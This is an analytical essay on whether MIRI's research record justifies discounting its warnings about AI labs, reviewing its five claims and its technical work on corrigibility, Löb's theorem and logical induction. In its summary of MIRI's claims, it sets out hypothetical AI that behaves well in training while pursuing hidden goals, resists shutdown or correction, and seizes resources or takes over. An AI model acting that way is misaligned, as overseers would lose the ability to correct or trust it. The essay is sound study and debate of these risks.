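# Does MIRI's research record justify discounting its critique of AI labs?

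## What does MIRI say is wrong with the labs' plans, and why is its record held against it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. MIRI holds that the companies building the most capable AI systems have no adequate plan for controlling the systems they intend to build, and that governments should stop them. Some of its critics, including people who have worked at those companies, reply that MIRI's research yielded little and its forecasts were wrong, so its warnings deserve less belief than they get. This reply raises the general question of when a speaker's record bears on their current claims.

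### From building AI to opposing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up AI development. He hoped to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual work a person can. According to Transformer's *Book Review* (2025), he soon concluded that such a system could be very hard to control and potentially deadly. By 2005 the institute was operating in Silicon Valley and had shifted its focus to these risks, which scientists in the field largely ignored at the time. It has been called MIRI since 2013.

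Yudkowsky worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. He and his colleagues sought a remedy in alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI treated alignment largely as a mathematical problem and asked how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker ought to work, a programme it called agent foundations. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) describes safety-minded technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, though this slightly overstates its focus on safety in the first few years. Its spending was modest, ranging from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024, with the peak in 2020. For part of its history, MIRI kept new research private by default for fear of speeding up others' progress towards superintelligence.

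On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fools' joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the announcement's opening line, which took it as obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public warning. By late 2025 it had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team drafting an international agreement, and it supported only a small amount of technical research. Its best-known product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a book for the general public whose title states its conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote it with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who had earlier worked at Microsoft and Google. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

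MIRI's early warnings drew attention and money to the technology it feared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of MIRI's fears, writes in his *Book Review* (2025) that the effort involved "funding DeepMind and inspiring OpenAI" and "backfired spectacularly". He quotes a passage in which MIRI's side mentions effects it now regards "with ambivalence or regret".

### The five claims

The book makes the case against the companies, and MIRI's free essay *The Problem* (2024) makes it more briefly. The case has five main claims.

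1. The leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence.
2. Their training methods give AI systems goals that nobody chose and nobody can check.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would, by default, cause human extinction.
4. Developers cannot trust methods that worked on weaker systems to work on the first system able to overpower humanity, and a failure there allows no second try.
5. The companies' plans are therefore inadequate, and development should halt.

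The evidence for Claim 1 is mostly the companies' own statements. They say they want AI general enough to do anything a human can do, and in July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find a way to steer AI systems much smarter than people. MIRI itself argues that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest, and MIRI sees no reason why AI should stay at the human level for long in science or engineering. Computer hardware is faster than neurons, and a developer can enlarge a system by connecting more chips.

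Claim 2 concerns deep learning, the method behind all current frontier AI. Engineers choose a large body of data and an automatic procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network step by step until the network's outputs score well. MIRI summarizes this by saying that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and it can cite lab researchers in support. In June 2024 Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that the field does not understand how neural networks work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it ridiculous to treat progress in studying the networks' internals as if it meant the problem was under control.

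MIRI says a system has a "goal" if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, as the chess program Stockfish keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does. This doesn't require anything like a human desire. Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, and MIRI thinks any system able to do so will be just as persistent. But training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well in training while steering towards something else. MIRI's favourite comparison is with evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving offspring but produced people who crave sugar and use contraception. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in 2025 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this comparison its central metaphor. He also retells the book's story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged that, in one version, ends up preferring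 strings of nonsense from other machines.

MIRI says the labs' plans could fail in two ways. Developers may choose a goal that has terrible consequences when a powerful system carries it out, or they may choose a good goal and fail to instil it in the system. MIRI considers the inability to instil any chosen goal the more basic problem, because today's methods can measure what a system does but cannot reliably verify what goal it is pursuing.

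Claim 3 concerns what a capable system would do in pursuit of almost any goal. It will do worse if people switch it off or rewrite its goal, and better if it controls more energy and materials. MIRI therefore expects a misaligned superintelligence to resist interference and gather resources. Even without malice, it might remove humans because they could build a rival to it, use up what they live on, or heat the planet past habitability while building machinery. Some economists' reasoning suggests that even a much stronger party gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

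MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. That estimate is far higher than most. Alexander's is below 25 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning whom MIRI quotes in support, has at different times given 10 per cent within 20 years and more than 50 per cent.

Claim 4 is about testing. Developers can study a weak system for as long as they like and correct it whenever it misbehaves, but they can't do this with a system strong enough to defeat every attempt at correction. The situation also differs for the system itself, because only the strong one has a real option of taking over. MIRI compares the tests to judging a candidate for high office by how he uses power in a board game while he knows that voters are watching. A good enough theory of how AI systems work might make up for this difference,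 as theory lets engineers build space probes they can never repair, but MIRI thinks nobody is close to having one.

Much of the dispute with the labs is about this claim. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that the book draws a sharp line between before and after when reality is continuous. He expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. If bad tendencies grow along the series, people will see them cause real but survivable harm well before any system could kill everyone. He says humanity would have many chances, though it might still waste them all. Defenders of the book replied that, however small the steps, developers must still apply lessons from systems that could not defeat humanity to one that could.

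In Claim 5, MIRI criticises the AI companies' plans and calls for a worldwide halt to AI progress. The criticism draws on the companies' conduct. When OpenAI announced its alignment team in 2023, it wrote that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI and that its existing techniques would not scale. Ten months later it disbanded the team amid resignations, and Jan Leike, who had led it, claimed that the company had given the work too few resources. MIRI also rejects the idea of having AI systems do the alignment research, since people would have to trust those systems first. As Alexander summarises the book's proposal for a halt, the leading countries would ban further AI progress by treaty, inspect any large collection of AI chips, forbid research that makes training cheaper, and enforce all this with military strikes as the last resort. The book predicts that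 this regime would last for decades.

A person could accept MIRI's verdict on the companies' plans and still reject its demand for a halt. Barak, for example, does not think AI is safe by default, but he rejects an almost total ban. Someone who thought the plans had a fair chance of working might also want a halt, given the stakes.

### The argument from the record

To discount a claim is to give it less weight because of who makes it. The argument for discounting MIRI's critique has three premises.

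- **A.** MIRI's track record, meaning what it has predicted, attempted and achieved, is poor.
- **B.** A record that is poor in these ways predicts poor judgement about the subject of the critique.
- **C.** Readers depend on MIRI's judgement, because they cannot settle the five claims for themselves.

It follows that readers should give the critique less weight than they would give the same critique from a source with a better record.

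Critics who assert premise A usually make one or more of three complaints. The first is that two decades of work on alignment produced little that anyone can use. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself in the comments on MIRI's fundraising appeal, said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 "resulted in (essentially) nothing", although he considered the agent foundations work a great success. The second is that MIRI did not expect deep learning to lead to powerful AI and has never properly explained its change of mind. Clara Collier's review of the book, Asterisk's *More Was Possible* (2025), has become a standard reference for this complaint. The third concerns fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or months. Alexander finds that the book still relies on this expectation, because its disaster story depends on a newly invented technique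 that suddenly turns one AI from safe to dangerous. A reader of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong also complained that the essay relies on very fast takeoff, and thought that even a three-year window with near-human AI would make it much harder to predict whether AI would take over.

People at the labs have used the record in this way, including in public. On or about March 29, 2023, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, later its head of mission alignment, judged that Yudkowsky's technical predictions had been almost all wrong and thought that others should dismiss him as a thinker. This account is second-hand, from Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024), but Achiam checked a draft for major errors before publication. Mowshowitz disagreed with him and asked two language models to grade the predictions. He considered their verdict "not bad". But when a reader asked one of the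 models the same question about Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of deep learning, it answered "Mostly True", so the grades are very weak evidence either way.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, used the record more narrowly in 2022, in a dispute over who better understood how scientific fields make progress. He cited Yudkowsky's wrong prediction that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and Yudkowsky's expectation that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry. The failed forecast at least concerns the same subject as the disputed judgement. Outside the labs, the best-known essay of this kind is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which he wrote because newcomers tended not to know the negative side of Yudkowsky's record.

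Lab researchers don't have to argue this way. Barak responds to the book's reasoning without bringing up its authors' past. Achiam has done something similar on other occasions. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* reproduces a post of March 23, 2024, in which he called "doomer arguments" themselves "generally poor", a criticism that doesn't depend on the record of the people making them.

The argument depends heavily on premise B, which is easy to overlook. Failing to solve a problem is weak evidence that someone can't recognise other people's failures to solve it, and they may even have failed because the problem is as hard as they say. A string of confident forecasts that went wrong is more damaging, because it bears on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. A figure like "upward of 90%" is credible only from a well-calibrated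 speaker. The record's relevance also depends on the reader's question. One commenter on the fundraising appeal asked what MIRI's past projects showed about its competence to run new ones, which is the right question for a potential donor but not for a reader who wants to know whether claim 2 is true.

Those who say that an argument should be judged on its own merits are denying premise C. They think an argument's quality screens off its source, meaning that once a reader knows how good the argument is, knowing who made it tells her nothing more. That is plausible for some of the critique, such as its claims about what the companies say they are building, which anyone can look up. It is harder to judge whether a method that worked on weaker systems will carry over to a superintelligence, since no such system exists to examine and most readers have no training in the subject.

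MIRI's own writing gives premise C some support. When it introduces its claim that developers cannot instil the right goals, MIRI mentions that it has spent "two decades studying the technical aspects of this problem". This asks readers to trust its experience, so it is fair for them to examine that experience. A few pages later, MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could solve alignment, "given the research community's track record to date". Having counted other people's record against them, MIRI can't easily argue that its own is irrelevant.

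### Four meanings of discounting

Giving the critique "less weight" can mean several things, and a record bad enough to justify one of them may not be nearly bad enough to justify another.

The mildest form of discounting is **not adopting MIRI's credence**. Moving one's belief towards someone else's because of who they are, without checking their reasons, is deference, and a reader may decline to defer all the way to 90 per cent. She does not need to show that MIRI's record is poor. It is enough that other informed people give very different numbers and that she has no strong reason to prefer MIRI's. But declining to defer is not enough to reject the demand for a halt. Alexander does not defer to anyone's 90 per cent, yet he finds it hard to get the chance of the full disaster within a decade below 5 or 10 per cent, and a risk of that size would still call for a serious response.

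A reader can go further and **trust MIRI's judgement less where argument does not settle the matter**. In the discussion under Barak's post, for example, one participant who sided with the book admitted that he had little more to offer on the before-and-after gap than a sense that it was obvious, and that the two camps seemed to have "a brute difference in intuition". The reader then has to ask whose intuitions have been more reliable in the past, and this is where MIRI's record is most naturally used. Using the record this way does not weaken MIRI's explicit arguments.

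**Not spending time on MIRI's arguments** is a decision about attention. Nobody can examine every warning of catastrophe, and Alexander admits to dismissing several, such as falling sperm counts, after a fairly shallow look. A speaker's record is a quick but crude way to choose what to read. It suits a busy outsider much better than an AI company, which has the staff to read a 39-minute essay and a large stake in whether the essay is right. Achiam's reported advice to dismiss Yudkowsky as a thinker amounts to advice not to spend time on his arguments. Failed predictions justify that advice only if his new arguments are also unlikely to be worth reading.

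Finally, someone might **treat MIRI's claims as false** because MIRI makes them. A poor record almost never supports this. Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10 per cent before she hears of MIRI, and would raise it to 30 on the word of an organisation she trusted. If MIRI's record leaves her with no trust in it, she stays at 10. To drop to 2, she would need evidence that MIRI is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is, or an argument against the claims themselves.

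## What did MIRI's technical research achieve, and what follows from that?

MIRI's research included two programmes that fared differently, which critics lump together when they say that two decades of work yielded little. From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations and published much of what it found. In 2017 it began a second programme, which it kept private and largely gave up on three years later. "Two decades" also overstates how long MIRI has focused on technical research. According to its January 2024 strategy update, its main work from about 2006 to 2012 was building communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funded MIRI, dates its full-time technical research to 2013. The shorter period makes the critics' complaint a little less damning, but it also weakens MIRI's own appeal to two decades of technical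 study.

### Why MIRI studied ideal agents

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. A forum post, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, reproduces the opening, which sets out three problems: how to create an agent that reliably pursues its assigned goals, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers improve it, since the first version will contain mistakes. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. MIRI found that nobody could answer many of the basic questions even for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and it didn't try to solve the problems for the AI systems of the time.

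Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, calls this kind of work "deconfusion", meaning making it possible for people to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today is not, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought that words like "optimization" and "aiming" were as poorly understood as "infinity" was then. He also cites Yudkowsky's parable about people trying to land a rocket on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics.

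Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried for a long time to write down why MIRI's research should matter for safety, and in 2017 settled on a fairly simple argument. He wrote that beyond some level of capability, people will not be able to step in and fix an AI system. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. Soares broadly accepted this but amended the last step. He thought small early mistakes would make a system extremely hard to align later, and compared them to an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He thought the most likely result of a serious flaw was a system that didn't work.

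Deconfusion is hard to assess. Soares says that machine-learning researchers don't use MIRI's theories and that "they're not supposed to". He also admits that outsiders have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. No company has built anything on these results, which does not show that they failed at their intended purpose, but it is unclear how anyone, including MIRI, would have noticed if they had.

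### Trusting a successor

A careful designer might let an AI system rewrite its own program or build a replacement only when the system can prove that the new version is safe. MIRI studied an idealised agent that takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Its successor will follow the same rule, so the first agent can infer that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action will be safe, the first agent also needs to establish that whatever T proves is true.

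A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 blocks that step. It states that if T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", then T proves φ. So T can prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T can already prove the statement itself. The agent has not yet worked out what its successor will do in every future situation, so it cannot have proved all those actions safe beforehand. When φ is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, because if T could prove that its own proof of "0 = 1" would make "0 = 1" true, T would prove "0 = 1" and be inconsistent.

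Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. An agent can avoid it by building a successor that uses weaker axioms, because a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation can then prove less than its parent, so repeated self-improvement eventually exhausts the system's proof strength. MIRI's researchers found partial remedies, such as the machinery Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built in 2015 to let a proof assistant reason about a copy of its own logic. In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI's fundraising appeal that year also listed the paper as forthcoming, but MIRI's survey of its public work for 2020 does not include it.

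Löb's theorem also gave MIRI a more encouraging result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Take φ to be "both cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, so □φ → φ holds, and by Löb's theorem φ follows. The programs therefore cooperate in a single encounter, with no history and no threats. Real programs cannot search for proofs for ever, but Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced his paper a year late, and also reported the second programme's disappointing results.

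The obstacle in its strict form applies only to systems that decide what to do by proving theorems about themselves, and no frontier AI system does this. It therefore explains little about how current AI might go wrong. It does show that a natural-sounding safety rule, "replace yourself only with something you can prove safe", fails for a reason few people would have guessed.

### Letting people press the off switch

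"Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, addresses the agenda's third problem. A corrigible agent lets its programmers correct it or shut it down. The paper reduces this to a toy case with a single shutdown button. The agent should pursue a normal goal, with utility U_N, until someone presses the button, and then pursue shutting down, with utility U_S.

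The obvious design gives the agent utility U_N, for its normal goal, when nobody presses the button and U_S, for shutting down, when somebody does. This fails because an agent that expects more utility from its normal goal has a reason to stop people from reaching the button, while one that expects more from shutting down has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it.

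Armstrong's idea was to compensate the agent so that it doesn't care either way. Let a be the agent's action before anyone decides about the button, and let p be the chance of a press. When someone presses, the agent gets U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Its expected utility is then

(1 − p) · E[U_N | no press, a] + p · (E[U_S | press, a] + f(a)) = E[U_N | no press, a]

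The agent's calculation no longer includes the chance of a press, so the agent gains nothing by changing that chance. Unfortunately, the calculation also leaves out everything else about the pressed case, so the agent plans as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. It has no reason to use resources to keep the button connected or to make sure that the machines it builds will obey the button too. It might even arrange for people to press the button in exactly those cases where its normal goal was going badly, because that would raise the average over the remaining cases, where nobody presses.

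The paper left the problem open. It listed conditions that a solution should meet and showed that none of the best available proposals met all of them. Other researchers took up this problem more readily than MIRI's work on logic. By Dewey's account, researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, were publishing on corrigibility by 2017, and Open Philanthropy's advisers consistently thought it more promising than the rest of agent foundations.

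The result also bears on the critique, because Claim 3 includes the prediction that a misaligned superintelligence would resist interference. The paper shows how hard it is to remove that tendency from an agent that maximises expected utility, even in a theoretical model with only one button. The mathematics can't establish whether trained neural networks resemble such agents closely enough for the result to apply to them.

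### Betting on unproved mathematics

Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what she believes. She gives a probability of 0 or 1 to any mathematical statement that her assumptions settle. Real people don't know all these consequences. Someone who has not calculated some distant digit of π would sensibly give a probability of one in ten that it is a 7, and would revise this if she noticed a pattern. There was no satisfactory general theory of how to assign and revise such probabilities until 2016, when "Logical Induction", by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, supplied one.

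The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share in the statement φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and its price on day n is P_n(φ), a number between 0 and 1. A slow process proves theorems, and D_n is the set it has proved by day n. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses, using a strategy that a computer can calculate in a reasonable (polynomial) time.

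In symbols, let T_i be what a trader buys and sells on day i at that day's prices. Let W be a way of marking every statement true or false that is consistent, in the sense of propositional logic, with D_n, and let W(T_1 + … + T_n) be the trader's net worth if W is how things are. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with D_n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

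Much follows from this condition. If the price of a statement swung forever between less than 0.4 and more than 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6, gaining at least 0.2 each time and never risking more than the cost of a share. That would exploit the market, so the price must settle down. By similar arguments, the paper shows that the final prices obey the laws of probability, and that the market learns to price a series of theorems correctly before the slow process proves them, provided that an efficient program can list the series. A logical inductor also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and to trust its future beliefs in a certain sense, which the theorem-proving agents of the previous problem could not do.

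The paper proves that such prices exist by giving an algorithm that computes them, but nobody could use it. The algorithm must simulate an ever-longer list of possible traders and search each day for prices at which all of them together can't profit. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the early prices may be badly wrong. And the theory covers belief but not action. Soares claimed only that it was now possible to write down a theory of this, which nobody could do a few years earlier. MIRI took the result seriously enough to check that it "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, a precaution that Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, described as paranoid.

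Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, concerns choices that somebody else can predict. In the standard example, a very reliable predictor offers you a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1 million only if the predictor expected you to leave the clear box. Under causal decision theory, the most widely held view among philosophers who work on such problems, you should take both boxes because the money is already in place. People who reason this way generally leave with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, you treat your decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also modelled, and choose the output that does best wherever the procedure appears, so you take only the closed box. Applying the theory generally requires working out what would have happened if a mathematical function had given a different output, and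 nobody has a satisfactory account of that. MIRI reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a related paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus". After talking to the few philosophers he knew had examined this work seriously, Dewey considered it a very significant step forward, though he noted that it had won few advocates in the profession.

Most people who have built on these results are at MIRI or close to it. Abram Demski's "Radical Probabilism" (2020), for instance, explains what logical induction implies for the theory of belief. In a 2025 comment on MIRI's fundraising appeal, a MIRI employee defended the programme, saying that many of the team's ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency in the broader AI sphere". That seems fair for corrigibility, which is now a common term in discussions of AI safety. The claim is harder to defend for logical induction outside a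 small circle of theorists.

### The research MIRI kept private

MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting new lines of research alongside agent foundations. In an update the next year, Soares explained the aim but not the details. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation, a machine's search for good solutions. These would apply as widely as gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, but would let designers see what the resulting system was doing. Unlike the earlier work, this programme needed engineers, who wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language in which programs resemble mathematics.

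MIRI withheld most of this work. Soares feared that publishing it might help others build dangerous AI faster. He also argued that researchers who knew they might publish an idea would shy away from ideas that could be dangerous, and at closed retreats researchers reported thinking more freely. He expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get criticism from outsiders, and show donors that the work was worth funding.

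Money was no longer MIRI's main difficulty. Its annual spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to more than four times that in 2020, but hiring was slower. In 2017 MIRI set out to hire ten research staff over the next two years. By May 2019, according to its *2018 in Review* (2019), it had added three, including the well-known Haskell programmer Edward Kmett, and expected to reach six to eight by the end of the year.

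In November 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and he thought it very possible that MIRI could resolve enough of its confusion in time to help whoever built advanced AI. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and some looked for something else.

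MIRI found nothing better. Its spending was lowest in 2022, after the cuts, though the agent foundations team kept its size through 2021 and 2022, before most of the technical work ended. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained its turn to policy and public warning, and noted that Soares and Yudkowsky both now thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its "current level of cognitive ability". They would rather people first found ways to make themselves smarter. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented from the new priorities in a footnote, saying that research was still what MIRI was comparatively best at.

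Almost all the evidence that MIRI's private research failed is MIRI's own statement, because so little of the work was published. There is no reason to doubt an organisation that reports its own failure. But outsiders cannot check why the research failed, which is what matters most here.

### What outside assessors concluded

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the first detailed assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), before the full-time research programme existed. He declined to recommend donations. He thought the institute published little for its size and had few objectively impressive achievements, and he complained that it avoided "feedback loops", meaning tests that would show it when it was wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director at the time, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either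 correct or had never been clearly answered in writing.

Karnofsky also disagreed with the institute's reasoning. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI, on which the whole research programme rested, would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. He also thought it over 90 per cent likely that a superintelligence would bring disaster even if its designers believed they had an airtight proof of its good intentions and a hundred brilliant people had checked it. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He aimed this second objection at MIRI's plan to solve the problem by theory, but it closely resembles MIRI's current criticism of the labs in Claim 4. A reader persuaded by it has a reason to distrust MIRI's old research programme and to take its present warning more seriously.

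The most thorough assessment came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months, four on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics and one on systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy sent most of them to seven computer science professors, a graduate student, and its own technical advisers, who included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as the main exception. According to one summary of the advisers' discussion, the five results together matched what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers also agreed strongly that the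 research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

Some features of the review soften this harsh verdict. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff. The outside reviewers never saw logical induction, the best result of the five, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. MIRI had also predicted that without much longer discussions, reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. The prediction came true, but it would also have come true if the programme were bad. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about the work.

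Open Philanthropy gave $500,000, a third of the yearly sum it had considered. It said this was partly to recognise that MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since as early as 2001, when few others were. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now thought there was a solid case that MIRI's research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable. It later gave about $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019) and $4.38 million in 2020.

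Dewey published his own estimates in 2017. He gave about a 25 per cent chance that agent foundations would apply to advanced AI at all, and about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version would significantly help developers if hardly anyone did other alignment research. He lowered the second estimate to about 10 per cent because he was about 75 per cent confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. His main reason for doubt was that he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone build or repair a real AI system. Soares pointed to probability theory, which has helped machine-learning researchers understand and justify their methods, and expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way.

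Dewey counted MIRI's record in its favour. He thought its staff had a good track record of thinking about the dangers of AI, and said it would be wrong to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1 per cent. The 2016 reviewers and Dewey were assessing whether the research was impressive and useful, and none of them took its weaknesses to show that MIRI was wrong about the danger.

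### What a failed programme is evidence of

MIRI's agent foundations research produced some good theory, but neither it nor the private programme produced a way to align an AI system. Critics tend to take this as a sign that MIRI is not very good, while MIRI's defenders tend to take it as a sign that alignment is hard. Both readings have some merit.

MIRI's failure is good evidence that the problem is hard only for someone who already thinks that MIRI was good. If a weak team would fail 95 per cent of the time on a hard problem and 70 per cent of the time on a tractable one, its failure multiplies the odds that the problem is hard by 95/70, or about 1.36. Someone who began at 50 per cent would move to about 58. If a strong team would fail 95 per cent of the time on a hard problem but only 30 per cent of the time on a tractable one, its failure multiplies the odds by more than 3, and the same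 person would move to 76 per cent.

The critics' inference has a matching weakness. To get from "MIRI failed" to "MIRI is incompetent", they need to assume that alignment was within reach, which MIRI denies in its critique. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that MIRI is weak or strong, and even odds that the problem is hard or tractable. Suppose also that strong and weak teams fail equally often at hard problems. After learning that MIRI failed, she should put the chance that MIRI is weak at about 57 per cent and the chance that the problem is hard at about 66. If she then becomes certain that the problem is tractable, the chance that MIRI is weak rises to 70 per cent. If she instead becomes certain that it is hard, the chance returns to 50. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

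Soares's third possible explanation, a flaw in the underlying theory, complicates this. A capable team can spend years on the wrong approach to a problem that others would solve another way, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy suspected in 2016. If it was right, the failure is little evidence about how hard alignment is or about MIRI's mathematical ability. But it is some evidence about MIRI's judgement of which approaches are worth pursuing, and Claim 5 partly relies on that judgement, since MIRI there dismisses the labs' chosen approaches.

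MIRI's reaction to the failure is open to criticism. It wrote in its 2020 update that disappointment with its own programme "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives". That is reasonable if the programme failed because alignment is hard, and perhaps MIRI should have become even more pessimistic about the alternatives. But if it failed because MIRI's leaders had poor judgment about what would work, they should have become less sure that the alternatives were hopeless, since they had relied on the same judgment to reject them. Soares said he didn't know which explanation was right, so he should have given some weight to the second and become at least slightly less confident in dismissing other people's plans. Readers can discount his dismissals slightly for the same reason.

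Any discount to MIRI's critique should be small, because picking a good approach is much harder than spotting the gaps in a bad one. MIRI's error in 2018 was being too optimistic about its own work. This shows that MIRI is unreliable at judging what will succeed, but not that it tends to see problems where there are none.

### The lack of hands-on experience

A more serious objection is that MIRI's researchers hardly ever worked with the kind of system they now warn about. In 2016 Open Philanthropy found that, apart from one recent hire, Jessica Taylor, they had "very little hands-on experience with machine learning". It considered this a problem because safety research seemed likely to work best close to cutting-edge machine learning. MIRI had just announced a machine-learning agenda, but the engineering programme that followed in 2017 aimed to find an alternative to gradient descent. In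 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". Its public work later included some analysis of machine learning, such as Evan Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, but this was also mostly theory.

This objection is stronger than the one from failure because it doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. Someone who trains neural networks constantly makes small predictions about what a change will do, and usually finds out within days whether they were right. Over years, this can give her a feel for such systems that she can't fully put into words. A theorist gets far fewer such corrections, as Karnofsky complained in 2012. This matters because the critique depends on what training produces, in Claim 2 about unchosen goals and in Claim 4 about whether methods carry over to much stronger systems.

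For Claim 2, MIRI can reasonably reply that people with the experience say much the same. It can cite Leo Gao and Neel Nanda, who worked at leading labs, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shares the fear of extinction but not MIRI's near-certainty about it. A reader who accepts the claim on their authority doesn't need MIRI's. A commenter on MIRI's fundraising appeal objected that Hinton's agreement about the danger doesn't show that Yudkowsky understands deep learning, and asked for a prominent researcher in the field who vouches for his technical competence. That is a fair request from someone considering deferring to Yudkowsky, but it has no bearing on whether Gao and Nanda are right.

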